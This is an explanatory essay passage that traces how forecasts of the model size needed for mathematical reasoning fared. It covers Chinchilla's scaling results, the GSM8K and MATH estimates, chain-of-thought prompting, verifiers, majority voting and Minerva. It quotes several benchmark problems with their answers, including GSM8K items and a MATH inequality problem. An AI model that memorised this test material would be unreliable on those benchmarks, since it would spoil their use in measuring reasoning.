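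DeepMind found that adding parameters, with the amount of training data held fixed, improved results only slightly on reasoning tests that did not let the model write out intermediate steps. Readers who saw only the shorter versions of this finding could easily conclude that DeepMind had found a limit on reasoning itself.

### Chinchilla

The fixed amount of data soon became the main problem. In March 2022 another DeepMind team, which included several of Gopher's developers, asked how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. The compute C needed for training is roughly

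C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A fixed budget can therefore pay for a large model that sees little text or a small one that sees a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. In one of their three methods they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

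All three methods suggested that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should use about 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of the extra compute into parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and models do best when this schedule matches the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so losses measured partway through a run were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended there. This distorted the comparison between short and long runs and made extra parameters look like a better use of computing power than longer training.

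By the new estimate, Gopher was about four times too large for its training budget. A common rule of thumb from this work is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. The 7.1-billion-parameter model, trained on the same 300 billion tokens as Gopher, had about 42. The conclusions about reasoning are therefore based on comparing a 7.1-billion-parameter model that had plenty of data with a 280-billion-parameter model that had far too little.

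Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, the second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. For Gopher the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text would have reduced the loss by only about 0.05. These numbers are rough, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, questions the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Rae and colleagues had already found that Gopher's loss was higher than the trend from the smaller models predicted, and they wrote that either it was under-trained or the trend changed at that size.

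To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. Professional forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on 58 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. The results on mathematics and logic were mixed.

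| Task | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Algebra | 25.0 | 31.0 |
| High School Mathematics | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| Elementary Mathematics | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| College Mathematics | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Formal Logic | 35.7 | 33.3 |
| Temporal Sequences | 19.0 | 32.0 |
| Logical Sequence | 36.4 | 64.1 |
| Logic Grid Puzzle | 35.1 | 44.0 |
| Mathematical Induction | 57.6 | 47.3 |
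| Logical Args | 59.1 | 56.2 |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on all three tasks where Gopher had fallen behind smaller models, so those declines did not persist as language modelling improved. It still got more than two-thirds of the questions on each task wrong. Its best result here was on Logical Sequence, but that test was short, as was Logical Args, where it did slightly worse. It gained little on common sense. Its score rose from 79.2% to 80.8% on HellaSwag, stayed at 81.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and rose from 70.1% to 74.9% on Winogrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

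The gains may not be entirely due to data. Hoffmann and colleagues also changed how the parameters were updated, kept a more precise copy of them during training, and altered the tokenizer, which they said particularly helped with mathematics and chemistry. The tokenizer change bears directly on Rae and colleagues' suspicion about numbers.

Chinchilla therefore weakens the evidence for the Gopher forecast without refuting it. Gopher was a poor test of scale because its parameter count had grown without a matching increase in training data. Chinchilla balanced the two better, but it made no breakthrough in mathematics either when it had to answer without working through intermediate steps. Because it used the same compute as Gopher, it was also a limited test of the forecast, which was about scale alone.

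It was also unclear whether Chinchilla meant advanced AI would arrive sooner or later. Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that people who extrapolate progress over time should expect advanced AI sooner, since developers could now get better models for the same money. But some forecasters guess how many parameters advanced AI needs, then estimate the cost of training a model that large. Models now seemed to need more data per parameter, so the same guess implied a higher cost and a later date. Shah was unsure whether these forecasters should also lower their parameter guess.

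## School word problems: the GSM8K estimate and chain-of-thought prompting

In October 2021, two months before DeepMind published its Gopher results, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They estimated that a language model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, some 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. By the end of 2023, a pair of models with 2.6 billion parameters in total had passed that score. Chain-of-thought prompting was introduced in the meantime, but it explains only part of the estimate's error, because the models behind the estimate already wrote out their working.

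### The problems

GSM8K has about 8,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps and needs only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. They paid people to write the problems and told them not to reuse settings or templates, so that a model couldn't do well by recognising a pattern and swapping in new numbers.

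In one GSM8K problem, Mrs. Lim milks her cows twice a day. She got 68 gallons yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. After selling some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon, she has 24 gallons left, and the question is how much she earned.

- This morning's milk: 68 − 18 = 50 gallons
- All the milk: 68 + 82 + 50 = 200 gallons
- Milk sold: 200 − 24 = 176 gallons
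- Earnings: 176 × $3.50 = $616

The difficulty is in working out which calculations to do, since each one is easy, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. A model that subtracts the 18 gallons from the evening's milk gets 64 instead of 50, and every later line is then wrong even if the arithmetic in it is correct. Cobbe and colleagues saw this as a basic weakness of models that write one token after another, because nothing in the process made them go back and correct a mistake.

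The answer key has mistakes too, so a perfect solver would score slightly below 100%. The workers solved each other's problems, and the team fixed or discarded the disputed ones. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreements on 1.7% of problems. One of the paper's three example problems has a wrong answer. Tina buys 36 cans of soda for six people, of whom three drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 cans, leaving 14, but the printed solution adds an extra 3 to the total and gives 11 as the answer.

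### Where 10¹⁶ came from

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models ranging from 3 billion to 175 billion parameters on the training problems and their written solutions. The models often made arithmetic mistakes, so the team marked the calculations in the training solutions. When a model wrote such a mark during the test, a calculator filled in the result. Each model got one attempt at each test problem.

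The 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems. Later papers give the score of the 175-billion-parameter model as 33% or 35%. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated a log-linear trend from their results and estimated that a score of 80% would require 10¹⁶ parameters, though they called the extrapolation naive.

Log-linear extrapolation from the two models alone roughly reproduces this estimate. If the larger model scored 33%, accuracy rose by about 8.5 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and would reach 80% at about 10^16.8 parameters. If it scored 35%, the rise was 9.8 points and accuracy would reach 80% at about 10^15.8 parameters, so a two-point difference in the larger model's score changes the required size by a factor of ten.

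They also estimated the effect of adding training problems instead of parameters. The results didn't follow a log-linear trend, so they gave only a rough minimum: the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times as much training data, or about 750,000 problems, to reach 80%. This estimate received less attention than the one for parameters, though a company could afford a dataset of that size.

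"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" notes in its account of training that it was important to let a model write the full solution before its answer. Fine-tuning the 6-billion-parameter model to give the answer directly lowered its score from 20.6% to 5.2%. On the paper's own trend line, a loss of 15 points is equivalent to making the model roughly 50 times smaller. The paper covers this result in two sentences and draws no conclusion from it about what larger models could do on tests that didn't let them write out their working, such as the ones DeepMind was about to publish for Gopher.

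### Choosing among a hundred attempts

Cobbe and colleagues didn't present 10¹⁶ as a limit on language models. They used it to argue for methods that would improve faster with size, and they proposed one. It adds a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, by running it twice over the training problems.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
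3. Train the verifier on these labelled solutions to give the probability that a solution is right.
4. For a new problem, have the generator write 100 solutions and submit the one to which the verifier gives the highest probability.

The generator trains only briefly because longer training makes its solutions too similar. Its single best guess keeps improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses is right goes down, so the verifier more often has no correct solution to pick.

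With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. The method improved the score about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the score was 55%. OpenAI also gave some of the problems to a small group of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%, compared with the system's 55%.

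The method saved parameters but used more computation to answer each problem. Having the small generator write 100 solutions and the verifier read them takes roughly seven times as much computation as having the 175-billion-parameter model write one. Accuracy for the smaller models rose with the number of solutions per problem up to about 400 and then fell, apparently because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly. A small verifier worked well with a large generator, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often relied on rough signs of a bad solution rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly.

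### Tennis balls and apples

Fine-tuning on written solutions required thousands of examples. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that eight examples in the prompt could be enough if the model was large. Their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrates the method with two short problems.

A standard prompt asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, and gives the answer, 11. It then asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answers 27, which is wrong. The chain-of-thought prompt changes only the solved example, which now explains that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then works through the apple problem in the same way, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the right answer.

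Chain-of-thought prompting resembles the scratchpads that Nye and colleagues had used for addition, but it uses ordinary sentences instead of a fixed layout and needs no further training. The same eight examples served for four collections of word problems.

Wei and colleagues tested three main families of models: Google's LaMDA, built for dialogue; Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022; and later versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The GPT-3 sizes are the researchers' best guess.

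| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 422 million | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
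| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's 56.9% narrowly beat the 55% that OpenAI had achieved with fine-tuning and a verifier. In every model family, the smallest models did worse when they wrote out steps, producing fluent but illogical reasoning and often no answer. Wei and colleagues wrote that the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Their results suggest this threshold is approximate, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score while LaMDA, at more than twice that size, gained only 8 points.

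These scores show how much a forecast can depend on the prompt. A line through the two larger PaLM models with standard prompting rises by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters and reaches 80% at about 10^18.8 parameters. With chain-of-thought prompting, the line through the same two models rises by about 29 points per tenfold increase and reaches 80% at about 10^12.5, or a little over 3 trillion parameters. The change of prompt reduced the estimated parameter count by a factor of more than a million, though neither line deserves much trust.

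Chain-of-thought prompting helped most on problems with several steps. On MultiArith, an older collection of such problems, it raised the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 7.3% to 73.7%. On a set of one-step problems, GPT-3's score fell from 90.9% to 88.8%. This is the pattern one would expect if writing out the steps helps by breaking up a calculation that is too long to do at once.

The researchers read 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what a larger model did better. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem and 18 to a missing step. The 540-billion-parameter version corrected many errors of both kinds. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and got 24 pieces, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches and divided by 6 to get 8. Giving the largest PaLM a calculator raised its score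 by less than 2 points, so arithmetic was by then a minor source of error.

### What the steps contribute

A worked example makes the model write an equation, lets it use more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers, and may help it access relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with three altered prompts. The results below are for the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems.

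| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then chain of thought | 6.1 | 43.6 |

Writing only an equation didn't help on GSM8K, so the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting there can't come just from writing the equation. It did help on MAWPS, where the equation is often easy to read off from the question. On harder problems, the model seems to need sentences to work out the equation. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. When prompted for only an equation, the model took 25% of the 20 minutes instead of the 4 points. When it wrote sentences, it first found that he scored 5 points in the second part, then added the 4.

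The dots tested whether a model only needs more computation. The model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation, which gave it many extra forward passes before answering but recorded no intermediate results. Its score did not change, so extra computation alone was not enough for these models, which had not been trained to use dots. Computation may still matter, because written steps also add forward passes, and the model may need both the extra computation and the intermediate results.

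Putting the reasoning after the answer tests whether the worked examples help by making the model recall relevant knowledge. The examples contained the same reasoning, but the model had to give its answer before writing any reasoning of its own. It did no better than with standard prompting. This suggests that the model benefits from writing out the steps before it answers, as the scratchpad experiments had also suggested.

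The style of the examples mattered less. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% with them. With each of three sets of solutions from GSM8K's training problems, written by people with no background in machine learning, it scored between 12% and 13%. All these scores are about twice the 6.5% from standard prompting, although a model of this size still failed most of the problems.

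### The players who got there first

Some users of GPT-3 had found chain-of-thought prompting about 18 months before Google's paper. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, people with early access to GPT-3 discovered it in July 2020, some of them through AI Dungeon 2, a text adventure game that ran on the model. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication problems when they asked directly for the answer, but they could often get it to solve one by writing a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step. The journalist Alex Reisner, writing in The Atlantic in 2026, credits gamers on the web forum 4chan with the discovery and argues that the AI industry copied their trick in its "reasoning" models.

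*NN Inner Monologue* also suggests why nobody saw this by default. People seldom show their working in ordinary writing, so a model that imitates such writing tends to answer at once, even when it can't compute the answer in a single forward pass. The page says that working in steps helps mainly larger models because errors compound from step to step, as they do across the columns of a long sum. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 95% of five-step problems, while a small model that gets each step right half the time solves about 3%.

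The delay between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper was worrying for people who test models for dangerous abilities. Andy Matuschak points out in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the delay lasted 19 months, and that researchers then learned that a model already in public use was much more capable than they had thought. He takes this as a sign that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

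The delay was partly due to poor communication, since users had noticed the effect within about two months of the GPT-3 paper. The 2020 model also may not have had all the ability that researchers measured in 2022, because the GPT-3 version that scored 46.9% on GSM8K was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further on more recent data. Matuschak's point holds for the general method, but we can't tell from the table above how many school problems the original GPT-3 would have solved in 2020 with the right prompt.

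### Five words and forty votes

In May 2022, Kojima, Gu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples weren't necessary either. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question. Once the model had written out its reasoning, they included that reasoning in a second prompt to get the final answer.

Adding this sentence to the prompt raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight solved examples without steps had raised it only to 15.6%. With the added sentence, the model also did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on 7,500 problems with full solutions. The largest PaLM improved by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0%. Accuracy rose steeply with model size when models wrote out the steps, but barely rose when they did not.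 Small models again gained nothing from writing out the steps.

The wording mattered a good deal. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, where the model scored 17.7% without any.

| Phrase added after the question | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
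| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

Phrases that called for reasoning helped, and irrelevant or misleading ones didn't, so the improvement didn't come just from adding words to the prompt. Reynolds and McDonell had already published the phrase about splitting the problem into steps in 2021, but they treated it as an example for one kind of task and didn't measure its effect.

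This result makes it hard to argue that the eight examples taught models how to solve word problems, because the five-word instruction contains no mathematics. The model must have acquired the ability earlier, though not necessarily from predicting web text. OpenAI had also fine-tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions and didn't publish all the details. PaLM's similar gain is some evidence that instruction fine-tuning wasn't essential.

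Another Google team found a way to use many attempts without training a verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in its choice of words, and took the most common final answer.

This majority voting can work even when most of the solutions are wrong. Suppose that 16 of the 40 solutions reach the correct answer, 18, and the other 24 reach ten different wrong answers. 18 wins because no wrong answer can get more than 15 votes. The method fails when one mistake is so common that its answer gets more votes than the right one.

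| Model | One solution | Majority of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001), 175 billion | 14.6 | 23.4 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002), 175 billion | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference, because the model gave nearly equal probabilities to all its solutions. Probability alone therefore couldn't separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, which helps to explain why Cobbe and colleagues had needed a separate verifier.

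### What reached 80%

The best of these scores, 78.0%, was just short of the target in the OpenAI estimate. Several systems passed that target in 2023. *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) lists the results published as of December 2023 and adds its own.

| System | Year | Parameters | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 2021 | 175 billion | 33–35 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned, with verifier | 2021 | 175 + 175 billion | 55 |
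| PaLM, chain of thought and majority voting | 2022 | 540 billion | 74.4 |
| ToRA-Code | 2023 | 34 billion | 80.7 |
| TinyGSM generator and verifier | 2023 | 1.3 + 1.3 billion | 81.5 |
| MetaMath | 2023 | 70 billion | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | not published | 97.0 |

ToRA-Code and MetaMath are versions of Meta's openly available Llama 2 models that researchers trained further on mathematics. A model with 10¹⁶ parameters would be more than 100,000 times the size of either one and nearly four million times the size of the TinyGSM pair.

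To build that pair, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, write 12.3 million school problems, each with a solution written as a short Python program. This cost about $3,600. They then fine-tuned small models from Microsoft's Phi family on this data. The 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 44.6% of the test problems before this training and 68.2% afterwards. A 125-million-parameter version, smaller than any of the GPT-3 models in the OpenAI experiments, reached 63.1%.

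They achieved the rest of the improvement with the method from the original GSM8K paper. They trained a verifier on the 7,500 original training problems, had the small model write 48 programs for each test problem, and submitted the one the verifier scored highest. This raised the result to 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's own 77.4%. Running the programs on a computer removed arithmetic errors, as the calculator had in 2021.

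The two teams got opposite results on whether the generator or the verifier should be larger. Cobbe and colleagues did better with a large generator and a small verifier than the other way round. Liu and colleagues scored 76.1% with a 125-million-parameter generator and a 1.3-billion-parameter verifier, and 71.7% with the sizes swapped. Their small generator had trained on so many problems that it was already fairly good, so it may have had more to gain from better selection among its answers.

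TinyGSM is a good counterexample to the idea that solving these problems takes an enormous number of parameters. It is weaker evidence that small models can learn to solve them unaided, because a much more capable model generated their training data. TinyGSM also makes the overlooked half of the 2021 forecast, about training data, look better. Cobbe and colleagues had guessed that reaching 80% with GPT-3 would take at least 100 times more training problems, and Liu and colleagues used about 1,600 times more, though with a far smaller model.

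GPT-4 scored 97.0% on GSM8K when Liu and colleagues had it write programs to solve the problems. That left little room for improvement, especially as around 1.7% of the problems may be faulty. GSM8K has since been of little use for telling the best models apart, and researchers have turned to harder tests and to altered versions of its problems. Despite such high scores, the computer scientist Ernest Davis concluded in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that no system at the time could reliably solve word problems that combine elementary mathematics with common sense. Reliability across all such problems is a higher standard than a good score on one collection.

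### Scale or method

Like the estimate for competition problems, the 10¹⁶ figure was conditional, and nobody has tested it directly by fine-tuning larger and larger versions of GPT-3 on the same 7,500 problems. As a forecast, it was too high by at least five orders of magnitude. One can credit the faster progress to better methods or to larger models.

The case for crediting method is that the same PaLM model's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when the examples in its prompt included working. Without working, the 540-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned to write solutions and given a calculator. Verifiers, voting and synthetic problems then raised scores further without a larger model. On this reading, the people who said in 2021 that scale alone would not bring multi-step reasoning were right, and the OpenAI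 team was right to respond to its estimate by looking for a better method.

The case for scale is that chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. The method added no knowledge and changed no parameters, and Kojima and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding one sentence to the prompt. It revealed an ability that larger models had already acquired from predicting text. Wei and colleagues drew the same conclusion, writing that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound" on what a model can do. Someone who predicted in 2020 that larger language models would learn to solve school word problems would have been right, even without foreseeing the prompting method.

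Both readings leave out training. According to Wang and colleagues, the two GPT-3 versions in the majority-voting experiments had the same number of parameters. They also received the same eight examples, but code-davinci-001 scored 14.6% and code-davinci-002 scored 60.1%. That difference is larger than PaLM's gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and neither model size nor prompting can explain it. OpenAI didn't publish how the training differed, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from more data and computation, which would count as scale in the broad sense, and how much came from better data or a better training procedure.

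The fine-tuned models of 2021 already wrote their solutions step by step, so a lack of written steps can't explain why the estimate failed. A line through their scores would put a 540-billion-parameter model at about 38% or 39%, and PaLM scored 18 points higher with eight examples in its prompt. PaLM had trained on 780 billion tokens, including program code, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. The line accounted only for the number of parameters, but within two years developers had also changed the training text, the number of practice problems and the number of attempts.

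Developers have since made written steps part of how they train models, and the resulting reasoning models have gone far beyond school mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions one from OpenAI that solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt in May 2026. Models can do much less without written steps. A 2026 study by Woodruff and colleagues, listed in Branwen's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, estimates that leading models answering directly succeed about half the time on problems that take a person three minutes. Many GSM8K problems take an adult less time than that, so current models may solve a good share of them without any working, a level that the 2022 trend line for standard prompting would have reached only at around 10^18.8 parameters.

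## Competition problems: the MATH estimate, the forecasters and Minerva

In March 2021, seven months before GSM8K, Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. They calculated that a language model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to solve 40% of them, the largest estimate of required model size from the period. In June 2022, a version of Google's Minerva with 62 billion parameters solved 43%, and a larger version solved 50%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score by then to be about 13%.

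### The problems and the people who tried them

GSM8K problems need only the four basic operations in the right order. Most MATH problems also need an idea. One asks for the smallest possible value of (a² + b²)/(a − b), where a and b are positive numbers, a is larger than b, and ab = 8. The trick is to notice that a² + b² equals (a − b)² + 2ab, which here is (a − b)² + 16. The expression then becomes

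(a − b) + 16/(a − b)

A standard inequality shows that this sum is smallest when its two parts are equal. That happens when a − b = 4, so the answer is 8.

MATH covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. It has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems, each with a full written solution. Only the final answer is graded. It must match the answer key, but equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 are both accepted. The problems aren't multiple choice, so a model can't score much by guessing.

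Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), and one with no strong feelings about it solved 13. Two who liked mathematics solved 14 and 15. The other two, who had both done well in competitions, solved 18 each (90%). One of them had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and made only arithmetic mistakes. These scores are rough because each problem counted for five percentage points. The 40% target in the size estimate matches the score of the student who disliked mathematics.

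### Twenty-six more tenfold increases

Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on AMPS, a large collection of easier mathematics, and then fine-tuned them on MATH. They also tested two sizes of GPT-3, which had not trained on AMPS. The models scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH.

| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 5.4 |
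| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.4 |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then fine-tuning | 6.9 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Fine-tuning | 5.6 |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 3.0 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Eight examples in the prompt | 5.2 |

The smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce the estimate by log-linear extrapolation. The larger one has 15 times as many parameters, or about 1.18 tenfold increases, and scored 1.5 points higher:

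- Gain per tenfold increase: 1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.28 points
- Further tenfold increases needed: (40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26
- Parameters needed: 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵

This line is based on models that span little more than one tenfold increase in size, and the estimate extends it by 26 more tenfold increases. On a test of 5,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score near 7% by 0.4 points. The same calculation would have given about 10²⁹ parameters if the largest GPT-2 had scored 7.3%, and about 10⁴⁵ if it had scored 6.5%. An S-shaped curve through the two original scores reaches 40% at about 10¹⁹ parameters.

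All these figures were far beyond what a company could build in 2021, so the exact exponent made no difference to the practical conclusion. But that conclusion assumed that a trend among small GPT-2 models would hold for much larger models used in other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues had little chance to check this, because OpenAI let outside researchers fine-tune GPT-3 only up to 13 billion parameters, and its service couldn't handle extra training on a collection as large as AMPS. The 175-billion-parameter model was shown eight problems with answers but no worked solutions, then had to answer immediately in at most 20 tokens.

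### What a small model gained from better data

AMPS contains over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and about 5 million problems that Hendrycks and colleagues generated with 100 scripts in the mathematics program Mathematica. After training on AMPS, the smallest GPT-2 did about as well on MATH as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 130 times as many parameters.

The paper that gave the 10³⁵ estimate also contained evidence that the right training text could replace a large increase in model size. The estimate held the training text fixed and varied only the number of parameters. But at the estimate's slope of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase, a 130-fold increase is worth less than 3 points, and the result did not show how much more could be gained from better data.

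Hendrycks and colleagues added about 3 gigabytes of questions and answers from Math StackExchange to the 0.3-billion-parameter model's training data, and its score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, which suggested that ordinary mathematical writing was of little use. The Google team that broke the trend a year later relied mainly on real mathematical writing, but used much more of it and much larger models.

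### Solutions that led the models astray

The fine-tuned models could answer directly or write a full solution first. The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9% when it answered directly and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that one wrong line led the model to make more mistakes. On the problem about a and b above, the model gave the right answer, 8, after a series of steps that didn't follow from one another.

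Even when the researchers gave the 0.7-billion-parameter model the whole reference solution except the final answer, which was often easy to read off from the last lines, it got only about 40% of the answers right. Training on written solutions was more useful, raising the largest model's score from 6.3% to 6.9%.

Later that year, OpenAI found the opposite on GSM8K, with easier problems and a larger model. Its 6-billion-parameter model did four times better when it wrote out solutions than when it didn't. Chain-of-thought prompting then also helped large models but not small ones. The GPT-2 result was therefore correct for the small models tested, and Hendrycks and colleagues didn't present it as permanent. They wrote that solutions could raise accuracy once models' mistakes in them no longer led to wrong answers.

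"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" expected larger models of the same kind to keep failing at MATH for years if scaling trends held, so it called for new algorithms.

### The forecasters' 12.7%

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the paper, commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH for the end of June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on the website Hypermind competed for a share of $5,000. Together they predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

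The forecasters already assumed that somebody would break the trend in the paper. Their optimism surprised Steinhardt, who said a model that solved more than half the problems would impress him. Another person had told the team that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had assigned almost no probability to a score that high. The date was a coincidence, and an announcement one day later would have made the 2022 forecast look much better. But Minerva's score also exceeded the forecast for 2024 and was within two percentage points of the one for 2025.

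### How Google built Minerva

Minerva is Google's PaLM with further training on technical text. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe 38.5 billion tokens of this text, 21 billion from papers on the preprint server arXiv and 17.5 billion from web pages containing mathematics. They also mixed in a little general text from PaLM's original training.

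Programs that clean web text for training often strip out formulas along with the page's formatting code, which can leave the words of a proof without its equations. Lewkowycz and colleagues selected pages that displayed formulas with the common tool MathJax, and wrote a cleaning procedure that kept the formulas intact. The model was still trained to predict the next token.

The prompt contained four MATH problems with full solutions, and Minerva wrote out its own solution to the next problem without a calculator. The largest version wrote 64 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Fine-tuning Minerva on the MATH training problems did not improve it further, although the same fine-tuning helped PaLM considerably.

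The table compares PaLM with Minerva at each size. The smaller versions of Minerva voted over 256 solutions.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The 62-billion-parameter version passed the 40% target with about a third as many parameters as GPT-3. Taken as a forecast, the estimate of 10³⁵ parameters was too high by 24 orders of magnitude.

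### Size, data and voting

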